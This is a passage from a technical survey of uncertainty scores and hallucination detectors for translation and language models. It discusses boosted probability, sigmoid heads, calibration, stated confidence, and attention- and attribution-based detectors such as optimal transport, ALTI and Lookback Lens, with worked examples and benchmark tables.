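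In the example, the drop from "begin" to "start" is 0.08, less than the required 0.12. The drop from "start" to "commence" is 0.14, which is large enough, but the search continues. If the next word is "go" at 0.03, the drop after "commence" is 0.15, also large enough. If the remaining probabilities then fall in small steps, the leading group is "begin", "start" and "commence". Each of these words scores 0.90, and "go" still scores 0.03. The fixed minimum of 0.005 excludes meaningless drops at the far end of the list, such as from 0.0002 to 0.0001, which are large only in relative terms.

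The score of a whole output is the average of its token scores. Dinh and Niehues tuned the two thresholds on development data for three models and then used the same values everywhere. LM-Polygraph, an open software library of uncertainty scores, now includes the method and computes the same average in its `lm_polygraph.estimators.boostedprob_score` module.

Because only the last large drop counts, the leading group can include unlikely tokens. If the top four tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.01, and the rest decline gradually, the last large drop comes after the third token. That token then scores 0.91, the group's total probability, even if it is wrong. Two native Vietnamese speakers checked the leading groups in 50 samples to see how often this matters. They accepted 89% of the grouped tokens for translation into English, but only 67% for English transcription.

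### How much boosting helps

The table shows Pearson correlations with automatic quality scores, averaged here over the models and language pairs in the final version of the paper. For translation, the scores come from XCOMET-XL, which compares the output with a reference. For the other tasks, they come from BARTScore, which uses the probability that the language model BART assigns to a text.

| Task | Raw probability | Entropy | Boosted probability |
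|---|---|---|---|
| Speech translation (Whisper, four languages) | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Text translation (three models, two language pairs) | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| News summarisation (three models) | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| School mathematics (three models) | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| University exams (three models) | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The raw-probability column makes boosting look better than it is. In the February 2025 version of the paper, Dinh and Niehues define this baseline as the product of the token probabilities, without dividing by length, and the final version repeats the same figures. The product shrinks as tokens are added. Twenty tokens with probability 0.9 each give 0.12, and forty give 0.015, so the baseline partly ranks outputs by how short they are. Fomicheva and colleagues avoid this by averaging the token log-probabilities.

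Entropy is a fairer comparison because it is also averaged over tokens. Boosted probability scores 0.06 higher than entropy on average across the 19 combinations of model and test set. More than half of that gain comes from one combination, Chinese–English translation by the DeltaLM model, where boosted probability scored 0.69 and entropy 0.08. Boosted probability did better than entropy in all six text translation tests, but usually by a much smaller margin.

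For summaries, the correlation between boosted probability and quality depends heavily on the quality measure. With Llama 3.2 3B, the correlation was 0.21 for BARTScore, 0.62 for ROUGE-L (which measures overlap with a reference summary) and 0.10 for BERTScore (which compares word vectors). It was 0.16 when a larger language model, Qwen2.5 72B, judged the summaries. Dinh and Niehues point out that nobody has shown that such measures are good enough to rank detectors outside translation.

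Dinh and Niehues also tested single words in English–German and English–Chinese translations that annotators had marked as good or bad. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures the correlation between two sets of yes-or-no labels and is 0 for guessing. Boosted probability scored 0.15 on English–German and 0.23 on English–Chinese, compared with 0.14 and 0.18 for raw probability. Entropy scored below zero on both, whereas Sarti and colleagues had found it at least as good as token probability for finding wrong words. Dinh and Niehues suspect that entropy fails on single words because it ignores which token the model chose. But entropy also ignored the chosen token in the tests by Sarti and colleagues, so the disagreement remains unexplained.

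### Scoring each token separately

Boosting corrects the probabilities after the model has computed them. Dinh and Niehues (2026), in *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity*, instead add a second output layer that does not force tokens to compete. The original model stays unchanged and still writes the text. The new layer takes the same final hidden state, computes a score $z_v$ for each vocabulary entry *v*, and converts each score separately with the sigmoid function:

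$$s_v=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_v}}$$

These values don't have to sum to one, so "begin", "start" and "commence" can all get 0.9.

Changing the function is not enough, because the training text contains only one continuation at a time. If one example has "I will begin" and another "I will start", ordinary training treats "start" as an error in the first and "begin" as an error in the second. The new layer therefore learns from the reference token $y^*$ and a sample *N* of ten other tokens, which excludes the leading group found by the boosted-probability method. The loss at each step is

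$$L=-\log s_{y^*}-\sum_{v\in N}\log(1-s_v)$$

The loss excludes tokens in the leading group other than the reference, so the layer isn't trained to treat them as either right or wrong. For the two larger models in the study, the remaining tokens are sampled as wrong examples in proportion to their frequency in the training data. With uniform sampling, frequent words would appear much more often as correct examples than as wrong ones, and the layer would learn to score them highly in every context.

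Leaving out the leading group can make a large difference. On English–German translations by DeltaLM, frequency-based sampling alone gave a correlation of 0.21, and leaving the group out raised it to 0.51. For a smaller transformer trained from scratch, the same change raised it only from 0.52 to 0.59.

The most informative results are those with human scores, in which the model rates other systems' translations. For Tower, a language model with 7 billion parameters that specialises in translation, these were the average correlations:

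| Test set | Softmax probability | Boosted probability | Sigmoid head | CometKiwi (supervised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT24, four languages | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Biomedical text, seven languages | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

CometKiwi was trained on human scores for data similar to WMT24, and it loses its lead on biomedical text. The sigmoid head performs better there, but boosted probability does nearly as well without any training.

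The question-answering results are weak compared with giving every answer the same score. Dinh and Niehues measured them by binary cross-entropy, which is $-\log s$ if an answer with score *s* is right and $-\log(1-s)$ if it is wrong, so lower is better. On school mathematics problems answered by the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo, the loss was 12.8 for softmax probability, 0.84 for boosted probability and 0.64 for the sigmoid head. A detector that gives every answer a score of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the sigmoid head's loss was 1.70, much worse than that of the constant score.

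The softmax loss is so high partly because an output's score is the product of its token scores, so a long correct solution can get a score near zero. The sigmoid head's token scores are multiplied in the same way. Cross-entropy penalises scores on the wrong scale as well as scores in the wrong order, so these results don't show how well the method ranks right answers above wrong ones.

### Training probability to follow quality

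Another option is to change the model so that better translations become more probable. *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* does this with several translations of each source sentence. Each translation *i* has a log-probability $z_i$ under the model and a quality score $q_i$ from an automatic estimator. With means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ over the *k* translations of one sentence, the loss is the negative Pearson correlation:

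$$L_{\text{Pearson}}=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{z_i-\mu_z}{\sigma_z}\cdot\frac{q_i-\mu_q}{\sigma_q}$$

For example, three translations have log-probabilities of −5, −7 and −9 and quality scores of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3. The most probable translation is only the second best, and the correlation between log-probability and quality is 0.5. If training swaps the first two log-probabilities, the correlation rises to 1 and the correlation term of the loss drops from −0.5 to −1. A second term raises the probability of the best translation, because the correlation doesn't determine the overall level of the probabilities.

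Wu, Lei and Monz used about 2,000 English sentences per language, each with 16 translations by GPT-4o-mini. Fine-tuning only on the best translation of each sentence slightly raised the rank correlation between probability and human scores, from about 0.515 to 0.54 for English–German. Increasing the model size from 7 to 13 billion parameters made almost no difference. With the correlation loss, the 13-billion-parameter model's probabilities correlated better with human scores than CometKiwi's scores did.

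The training also improved the translations. Translation systems normally search for a highly probable output, which helps only if probable outputs are good. After training, beam search with five candidates did about as well as drawing 100 translations and using a quality estimator to pick the best. Bilingual annotators rated 200 English–Chinese translations at 5.49 out of 6 on average, up from 4.77 for the model without this training.

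No one had to label translations for this training, but it still relied on human labels indirectly, because the quality scores came from a large version of CometKiwi that had learned from human ratings. The model could therefore have learned CometKiwi's mistakes. However, the improvement also appears on other automatic measures and in the human evaluation, so it isn't just an artefact of CometKiwi.

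### Fluent continuations that ignore the source

Boosted probability is based on the assumption that leading candidates are good candidates, which fails for weak models. Whisper Tiny, the smallest Whisper model, translated a Chinese sentence about an invention that gave us trains, cars and other vehicles as "There we have it." After "There we", its leading candidates for the next word were "are", "have" and "go". All three are good English but unrelated to the source, yet boosting raises their scores. For the weakest Whisper models, boosted probability was a worse indicator of quality than raw probability, and Dinh and Niehues recommend using a stronger model to score their output.

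### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

Larger language models also make confident errors, even when they have the relevant information. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such errors in seven open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They first selected factual questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, one using the most probable token at each step and five using some randomness.

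They then put each question in a different context. One prompt imitated a child asking for help with a school project. The other, which contained a few deliberate spelling mistakes, described two students, Alice and Bob, who only needed to pass a test. If the model now answered incorrectly, the researchers measured its certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the probabilities of the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of several sampled answers.

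The threshold between certain and uncertain answers was set to minimise the number of wrong answers above it plus the number of right answers below it, in a sample with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above the threshold, depending on the model and the measure of certainty. For the base version of Mistral-7B with the child prompt, about 20% of errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. For the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. The certainty of Gemma-2-27B's errors was about the same as that of Gemma-2-9B's, or slightly higher.

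These percentages are shares of the errors, not of the confident answers. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, 700 of them with high certainty, and makes 20 of its 100 errors with high certainty. Then about 97% of its confident answers are correct, but a detector that relies on certainty misses a fifth of the errors. The researchers also chose prompts that tended to cause errors on questions the model could otherwise answer correctly, so the rates may not apply to ordinary questions.

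The two prompts produced confident errors on the same questions more often than chance would predict. When confidence was measured by first-token probability, 18% to 36% of the questions with a confident error under either prompt had one under both. For random sets of errors of the same size, the overlap was 3% to 13%. Some questions evidently produce confident errors repeatedly, so trying a second prompt won't always expose them.

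Six correct answers are only indirect evidence that a model has the right information. A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), tested this classification with *steering*, which pushes a model towards correct answers by changing its hidden states while it writes. This should work only if the model has the information. Steering reduced errors by up to 22% on questions classified as known, and by less than 8% on the others. The difference supports the classification, although most of the errors on known questions remained. In this study, 9% to 43% of the errors on known questions occurred with high certainty.

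In 2026, *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* measured how much probability the correct answer had when a model gave a wrong one. The study covered Qwen and Llama models from 0.8 to 72 billion parameters and added up the probabilities of different tokens that express the same answer. In 16% to 47% of the errors by instruction-tuned models, the correct answer had substantial probability, and this share rose with model size.

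The errors counted in the figure of up to 47% were not necessarily confident ones. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.3, the wrong one can have at most 0.7, and a detector can pick up that split. The hardest errors to detect are those like Mistral's, where the wrong first token has a probability of 0.9, leaving at most 0.1 for everything else.

### Asking the model about its answer

Another way to estimate confidence is to ask the model whether its answer is correct. In *P(True)*, a method that Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, a new prompt contains the question and the proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The detector then reads the probability that the model gives to the word "True":

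$$P(\text{True})=p(\text{“True”}\mid \text{question, proposed answer})$$

Different phrasings of the answer no longer split the probability, because the only relevant options are "True" and "False". This solves the first problem, but the second may remain, because a model that is confident in a false answer may also be confident that the answer is true.

*Stated confidence* uses what the model writes in its reply, such as "80%" or "fairly certain". It needs no access to the model's probabilities, so it also works with services that return only text. How well it works depends on the model. In the 2026 study by Dinh and Niehues, Tower's training had included judging translations, and its ratings of its own translations had a correlation of 0.29 with automatic quality scores, compared with 0.47 for the sigmoid head. For the much smaller OLMo, the correlations were 0.09 for its own ratings and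 0.61 for the sigmoid head.

Marashian and colleagues asked the model to rate its confidence in a translation in four ways. It rated either each word or each token, using either a number from 0 to 1 or one of six phrases from "very uncertain" to "very certain". In a fifth method, the model listed the parts of the translation it was unsure about. The researchers wrote the prompts using English–Czech development data from Aya23. The table gives the average F1 for finding wrong tokens and the average gap between confidence and accuracy (a smaller gap is better).

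| How the model states its confidence | F1, Aya23 | F1, Llama3-70B | Gap, Aya23 | Gap, Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of doubtful parts | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Number for each word | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Phrase for each word | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Number for each token | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Phrase for each token | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

No method had the best F1 for both models. Stating confidence as a phrase for each word detected errors best with Llama3-70B and worst with Aya23, even though this method's gap between confidence and accuracy was the smallest for Aya23 and tied for the smallest for Llama3-70B. Token probability and entropy had F1 scores of 0.12 to 0.13. Stated confidence outperformed them most on Llama3-70B's English–Japanese translations, where stating confidence as a number for each word scored 0.09 higher than either.

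Stated confidence beat both internal scores by a statistically significant margin in five of the ten combinations of model and language. The internal scores did not significantly beat all five kinds of stated confidence in any combination. The comparison somewhat favours stated confidence, because it includes five kinds of stated confidence and only two internal scores.

Asking for numbers also produces coarse ratings. Both models gave only multiples of 0.1, and 97% of Aya23's word ratings were multiples of 0.2. Many words therefore get the same rating, and a user can't set a threshold that separates them. When rating whole words, both models flagged too much punctuation and too few nouns and names.

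### The same scores on translation and mathematics

A score that works well on translation may do badly on questions with one right answer. Dinh and Niehues ran several scores on both kinds of task, using LM-Polygraph for the summaries and questions. They included *Monte Carlo sequence entropy*, which draws several outputs $y^{(n)}$ from the model and averages their negative log-probabilities:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(y^{(n)}\mid x)$$

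In self-judging, the model gives its own output a quality score. The table shows correlations with the automatic quality scores described earlier. NLLB, a dedicated translation model, cannot judge its output, and Tower often failed to return a single score in this test.

| Task and model | Entropy | Monte Carlo entropy | Self-judging | Boosted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, NLLB | 0.48 | 0.30 | n/a | 0.53 |
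| English–German, Tower | 0.40 | 0.30 | n/a | 0.41 |
| Chinese–English, NLLB | 0.21 | 0.34 | n/a | 0.29 |
| Chinese–English, Tower | 0.23 | 0.24 | n/a | 0.24 |
| Summaries, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

Boosted probability ranks first or ties for first on three of the four translation tests and on the summaries. On mathematics, it scores below self-judging and Monte Carlo entropy, and ordinary entropy's score drops to almost zero.

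One likely reason that probability can fail to match correctness in mathematics is that token scores are averaged. A solution can be worded in many ways but has only one correct result, so a wrong number can make it useless even if most of its tokens are fine. If 99 tokens score 0.95 and a wrong digit scores 0.2, the average falls only from 0.95 to 0.94. In translation, a bad output more often has problems in many places, which lowers the average more. Even in translation, using the lowest token score instead of the mean raised the average correlation of boosted probability from 0.31 to 0.37 on development data for three models. Self-judging avoids the averaging because the model rates the solution as a whole.

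The mathematics ranking is less certain than the translation ranking because BARTScore measures how probable a text is, not whether the final number is right. When Qwen2.5 72B judged the solutions instead, entropy's correlation for Llama 3.2 3B fell to −0.20, while boosted probability's was 0.13. Self-judging also needs a capable model, and its correlation on the same mathematics problems was 0.02 for Bloomz, which has only 560 million parameters.

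## Attention and source contribution as error signals

Token probabilities measure how likely each word is, but not what made it likely. A translation system can write a fluent English sentence mostly from the patterns of English, using little of the source text. Its use of the source should then be unusual, and researchers have looked for this in the attention weights and in estimates of how much each source word contributes to the output.

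Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, sorted the unsupported output, or hallucinations, of a German–English system into three types:

- A *fully detached* translation has nothing to do with the source. A sentence about opening the windows of a room and enjoying the view became "The staff were very friendly and helpful."
- A *strongly detached* translation keeps a small part of the source. A complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm became a statement about a hotel in the centre of Stockholm.
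- An *oscillatory* translation repeats itself, as in "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia."

They do not count mistranslated names or missing clauses as hallucinations, because such output still shows an attempt to translate the source.

### Attention entropy and ignored words

At each step *t*, the decoder of a translation system spreads its attention weights $a_{t,j}$ over the source tokens *j*. *Attention entropy* measures how widely it spreads them, averaged over the *T* tokens of the translation:

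$$H=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j} a_{t,j}\log a_{t,j}$$

With three source tokens, the entropy is 1.10 when the weights are equal, 0.64 when they are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and 0 when one token has all the weight.

Neither high nor low attention entropy reliably indicates an error. A decoder that makes little use of the source might spread its attention evenly, which gives high entropy, or put nearly all of it on a full stop, which gives entropy as low as focusing on the right noun would. This may be one reason why attention entropy, averaged over all heads, was such a weak score in Fomicheva and colleagues' study of six language pairs.

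Other early detectors look for specific attention patterns. One measures the share of attention that goes to the end-of-sentence token, which carries little information about the source. Another adds up the attention each source word receives over the whole translation and reports the proportion of words with a total below 0.2. A high proportion means the decoder has made little use of the source.

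### Comparing attention by optimal transport

Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, proposed a more general test, which measures how far a translation's attention differs from normal. They average the heads of the last decoder layer and then compute the share of attention that each source token receives over the whole translation:

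$$\pi_j=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_{t,j}$$

Suppose the source consists of "Guten", "Morgen" and the end-of-sentence token, and the system writes two tokens. In a good translation, the first output token might have attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on the three source tokens, and the second 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Averaging these weights gives the source tokens shares of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. In a hallucination, both output tokens might have weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, so the shares are also 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8.

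*Optimal transport* treats two distributions as piles of earth and finds the way to turn one into the other that takes the least work. The work depends on how much earth has to move and, in some versions, how far. Mathematicians call this minimum amount of work the Wasserstein distance, and the two versions used in the study are named after it.

*Wass-to-Unif* compares the attention shares with an even distribution over the *n* source tokens. Moving a unit of attention costs the same whatever the distance, so the cost is simply the amount that has to move:

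$$W=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|\pi_j-\frac{1}{n}\right|$$

This gives 0.18 for the good translation and 0.47 for the hallucination.

*Wass-to-Data* compares a translation's shares with those of good translations. It multiplies each amount that has to move by the number of positions it moves, then adds the results. Turning the hallucination's shares (0.10, 0.10, 0.80) into those of the good translation (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) means moving 0.35 two places and 0.30 one place, so the distance is 0.35 × 2 + 0.30 × 1 = 1.00. For another good translation with shares of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, only 0.05 has to move two places, so the distance is 0.10.

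The comparison set comes from 250,000 good translations by the same system. For each new translation, the detector draws up to 1,000 of these of similar length (within 10%), computes the cost for each and averages the four lowest. A combined detector, *Wass-Combo*, uses the Wass-to-Unif score if it is higher than 99.9% of the scores in the held-out data, and the Wass-to-Data score otherwise.

The detector needs no examples of hallucinations, but its designers chose the good translations with COMET, a quality measure that uses references. Without this filtering, the AUROC of Wass-to-Data dropped only slightly, from 0.842 to 0.833.

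### Attention is not attribution

An attention weight doesn't show how much a token contributes to the output. Each head adds up transformed vectors in proportion to their weights, so a large weight on a very short vector has little effect. In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) found that most heads in NLLB, a translation model for about 200 languages, put about 75% of their attention on the end-of-sentence token. That token's encoder hidden state is roughly ten times smaller than those of other tokens. If the transformed vectors for the end-of-sentence token and one other token have lengths of 1 and 10 and point in the same direction, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give contributions of 0.75 and 2.5, so the end-of-sentence token supplies only 23% of the sum.

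The last layer's attention is also only one part of the computation. Before that layer, the encoder has already mixed information from the whole source sentence into each source vector, and the decoder has information from the translation so far. *Attribution* methods try to trace a prediction back through all the layers to the original tokens.

ALTI+, usually shortened to ALTI, does this by rewriting the output of each transformer block as a sum of vectors, one for each input token. It estimates how much each vector contributes to the sum and combines these estimates across layers. The result is a contribution $c_{t,j}$ of source token *j* to target token *t*. The *source contribution* of a translation is the average total over its tokens:

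$$\text{source contribution}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_j c_{t,j}$$

If the source contributes shares of 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to the predictions of a translation's four tokens, the translation's source contribution is the average of these shares, 0.35. The remaining 0.65 comes from the words the system has already written.

*Layerwise relevance propagation* works backwards from the prediction. Each unit of the network has a relevance score, which it divides among the units that fed into it. In the version that translation researchers have used, only positive inputs count. If unit *i* sends the input $z_{ij}$ to unit *j*, and we leave out bias terms, its relevance is

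$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{\max(z_{ij},0)}{\sum_k \max(z_{kj},0)}\,R_j$$

For example, a unit with relevance 1 and inputs of 3, 1 and −2 passes back 0.75, 0.25 and 0 to those inputs. Attention layers need a separate rule, but total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. The contributions of source tokens and earlier target tokens therefore add up to 1 at each step of a translation.

### The German–English test

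Hallucinations are rare in good translation systems, so earlier studies often provoked them by corrupting the input or the training data. To study natural ones, Guerreiro and colleagues trained a transformer on two thirds of a collection of 5.8 million German–English sentence pairs and had it translate the rest, about 1.3 million after cleaning. For each of several detectors, they took the 250 most suspicious translations and another 250 from the most suspicious 0.4%. Professional translators labelled 2,048 of the resulting 3,415 translations as correct, 294 as hallucinations and 1,073 as having other errors.

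Sequence log-probability was the best detector of hallucinated translations that did not use references, and it performed about as well as COMET, which does. The share of attention on the end-of-sentence token was useless because nearly all the translations it flagged were correct. The proportion of ignored source words came second to log-probability, but log-probability also flagged nearly all the hallucinations found this way. Some of the translations flagged for ignored source words had attention that ran diagonally, word by word, and stopped early, rather than falling on punctuation. Most of these translations were incomplete.

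The translators saw only output that at least one detector had ranked as suspicious. The test therefore can't be used to measure how many hallucinations all the detectors missed, and its correct translations are unusually hard to tell from wrong ones.

Two teams then reported improvements on the same translations, one using optimal transport and the other using ALTI. The table gives the transport study's AUROC values for all hallucinations and for each type. CometKiwi is a supervised quality estimator, and LaBSE is a separate model that compares the meanings of the source and the translation.

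| Detector | All | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored source words | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Sequence log-probability | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Wass-to-Unif | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Wass-to-Data | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Wass-Combo | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| ALTI source contribution | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| CometKiwi | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
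| LaBSE | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Wass-Combo's lead over log-probability comes almost entirely from oscillatory (repetitive) translations, and part of that lead may reflect length more than attention. Repetition makes a translation too long for its source, and Wass-to-Data compares that translation with good translations of the same length, which usually have longer sources. When the researchers ignored length in choosing the comparison set, Wass-to-Data's AUROC dropped from 0.84 to 0.81.

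The combined detector also depends on the threshold for switching between its two scores. Raising the threshold from the 99.9th to the 99.99th percentile lowered its AUROC to 0.85, and the researchers compared these settings on the test translations. Even with the better setting, catching 90% of the hallucinations meant flagging 48% of the other translations, compared with 59% for log-probability and 27% for LaBSE. The detector missed translations that copied the German source, because copying produces an ordinary word-by-word attention pattern.

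ALTI outperformed log-probability only on the most severe hallucinations, translations fully detached from the source. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, set each detector's threshold so that it caught 90% of these translations. Of the translations ALTI flagged, 67% were fully detached, compared with 31% for log-probability. The corresponding figures for all hallucinations together were 12.5% and 13.9%. A likely cause is that ALTI's score averages source contribution over all tokens, which can hide a few invented ones. If 16 tokens of a translation have a source contribution of 0.6 and four invented ones have 0.2, the average is still 0.52.

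Even an imprecise detector can be useful if the system can replace what it flags. Guerreiro and colleagues took 200 translations that log-probability had flagged, generated ten alternatives for each with Monte Carlo dropout, and kept the one a quality estimator scored highest. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%. Dale and colleagues found that choosing the alternative by ALTI worked about as well, so the whole procedure can run without a second model.

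### Contributions that stay the same

A translation system may still use the source when it hallucinates, but use it wrongly. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) provoked hallucinations in an English–Chinese system by misspelling or capitalising words in the source sentence, or adding a word at its start. They then compared each hallucination with the system's translation of the unaltered sentence. According to relevance propagation, the source contributed slightly more to the hallucinations, by about 0.1, although it is usually assumed to contribute less.

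The researchers also found that in hallucinations, most of the contribution came from a few source tokens, often near the beginning, and this pattern hardly changed from one step to the next. In normal translations, the contributions moved through the source as the translation progressed.

To measure this, they compute the cosine similarity of the source contributions at neighbouring steps, $u$ and $v$:

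$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_j u_jv_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j u_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j v_j^2}}$$

If the contributions change from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the similarity is 0.26. If they change only to (0.75, 0.15, 0.10), it is above 0.99. The full measure can average the contributions over a few steps before comparing them.

Xu and colleagues trained a very small network, with fewer than 400 parameters, on about 1,000 examples that they had created and labelled automatically by altering inputs. Its features were the similarity scores and the contributions of the first and last source tokens. They then tested it on natural translations that bilingual annotators had labelled, 423 from German into English and 408 from English into Chinese:

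| Detector | German–English AUROC | English–Chinese AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation features | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| The same, without step similarity | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| The same features from attention weights | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Translation probability | 0.38 | 0.50 |

The gap between the first and third rows is direct evidence that attribution can reveal more than attention, since the features were otherwise the same. The last row contradicts the earlier finding that log-probability was the best detector. The test data probably explains much of this. The texts were EU legislation and TED talks, which differ from the training data, and most of the selected translations had low automatic quality scores. Xu and colleagues found that rare words gave some faithful translations low probabilities, while common words gave some hallucinations high probabilities.

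A small test under more realistic conditions used 10,000 ordinary news sentences. Of the 20 translations that the relevance detector ranked as most suspicious, 45% were hallucinations. Requiring a second detector, based on sentence similarity, to agree raised precision to 89%, but only nine translations met this condition.

Xu and colleagues' finding that hallucinations draw slightly more on the source seems to conflict with ALTI's success at detecting fully detached translations. The two studies used different attribution methods, and Xu and colleagues relied on altered inputs, so it isn't clear whether their finding holds for natural hallucinations.

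### Eighteen translation directions

The German–English results all came from one language pair and one model. For HalOmi, Dale and colleagues used the smallest NLLB model, with 600 million parameters, and had professional translators annotate 144 to 197 translations in each of 18 directions. Sixteen directions are between English and eight other languages, five with plenty of training data and three (Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba) with little. The other two are between Spanish and Yoruba.

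The annotators recorded whether a hallucination affected one or two words, part of the translation or all of it, and they graded omissions in the same way. The researchers took all pairs of translations with different grades and calculated the share that each detector ranked correctly. Guessing gives 0.5, as with AUROC. These are the averages over the 18 directions:

| Detector | Hallucinations | Omissions |
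|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| ALTI, source contribution to each target token | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| ALTI, use of each source token | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Optimal transport on attention | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| COMET-QE | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| LaBSE | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| XNLI | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The attention detector, which had beaten log-probability on German–English, performed close to chance. HalOmi had to reimplement it from its description, but this version came within 0.02 of the published AUROC values on the original test data, so a faulty copy can't explain much of the drop. NLLB's heavy attention to the end-of-sentence token is a more likely cause, though excluding this token from the calculation raised the best hallucination score only to 0.55. The same detector worked fairly well for omissions, perhaps because attention shares are better evidence of which source words the decoder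 skipped than of which target words it invented.

Log-probability and ALTI were more reliable, but they made different mistakes. Given only the rare word "Kemet.", NLLB correctly left it unchanged in Spanish, but it translated a timestamp as a sentence about a social security bill. The correct translation has a lower log-probability than the invented sentence (−2.76 compared with −2.40), so it looks more suspicious by that measure, but its ALTI source contribution is higher (0.69 compared with 0.23).

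Internal scores compared best with external models when training data were scarce, mainly because the external models got worse. XNLI tests whether the source and the translation imply each other. Its score for detecting any hallucination or omission fell from 0.79 in high-resource directions to 0.52 in low-resource ones. LaBSE fell from 0.83 to 0.67, while log-probability, an internal score, fell only from 0.69 to 0.67. BLASER-QE, a quality estimator built on multilingual sentence representations, was the exception among the external models and still scored 0.79 in the low-resource directions.

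The team also tested whether artificial hallucinations are a good substitute for natural ones. They weakened every attention layer that connects the decoder to the source, reducing its output to 30% of normal strength. On the resulting translations, ALTI scored 0.83 and log-probability 0.72, whereas log-probability had scored higher on natural hallucinations. Weakening the connection to the source directly lowers the source contribution that ALTI measures, so such a test favours ALTI. This is also a reason for caution about the hallucinations that Xu and colleagues provoked by altering sentences.

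For single words, ALTI did better than log-probability, which tends to be low at the start of a word or sentence whether or not there is an error. Dale and colleagues also tried a contrastive score, which subtracts the token's log-probability when the source is empty:

$$\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)-\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},\varnothing)$$

A value near zero means the source made the word no more likely. In high-resource translation directions, this value detected invented words better than ordinary log-probability. Combining probability and contribution scores worked better than using either alone, but the combination had to be fitted on labelled words.

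Optimal transport can also detect hallucinations without attention. *OTTAWA* (Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2024) uses it to match words in the translation with words in the source, based on word vectors from a separate model. It assigns words without a good match to a special "null" entry. Many unmatched words in the translation suggest a hallucination, and many in the source suggest an omission. On the HalOmi data, the method was competitive with the best internal and external detectors. This suggests that the earlier detector's weakness was its attention weights, not the transport calculation.

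### Additions by language-model translators

General language models make subtler additions when they translate. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026) describes examples from a commercial translation service. In one, an English sentence about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" did not name a country, but the Dutch translation attributed the programme to North Korea. The addition is fluent, plausible and only a few words long.

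When attention weights are unavailable, a separate alignment model can match the source and target words of a translation instead. One detector built this way flags any run of two or more target words without a match. In a test on 197 English–Italian translations, 22 of which contained a small addition, it found 17 of the 22 (recall 0.77) but also flagged 59 translations without a labelled addition (precision 0.22). A supervised quality estimator raised no false alarms but found only 18% of the additions. The five additions that the alignment detector missed were single words, and flagging single unmatched words would have produced too many false alarms.

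Some of the false alarms came from alignment errors, such as when Italian needed several words for "get". Others were words that had no source but weren't mistakes. A newer language model wrote "New South Wales" where the English had only "NSW", and turned "Al's was around the corner" into a sentence about Al's shop. Human translators add such clarifications deliberately. Only three of the 59 false alarms were strictly of this kind, but even a perfect measure of source contribution would still flag them.

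### Attention to the context in language models

A decoder-only model divides its attention among the prompt, any documents and its own answer. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu et al., 2024) uses this division to detect *contextual hallucinations*, in which a model has the correct facts in its prompt but writes something they do not support.

For each head, they compare the average attention weight on the context tokens, $\bar{a}_{\text{ctx}}$, with the average on the tokens that the model has already written, $\bar{a}_{\text{own}}$. The head's *lookback ratio* at each step is

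$$r=\frac{\bar{a}_{\text{ctx}}}{\bar{a}_{\text{ctx}}+\bar{a}_{\text{own}}}$$

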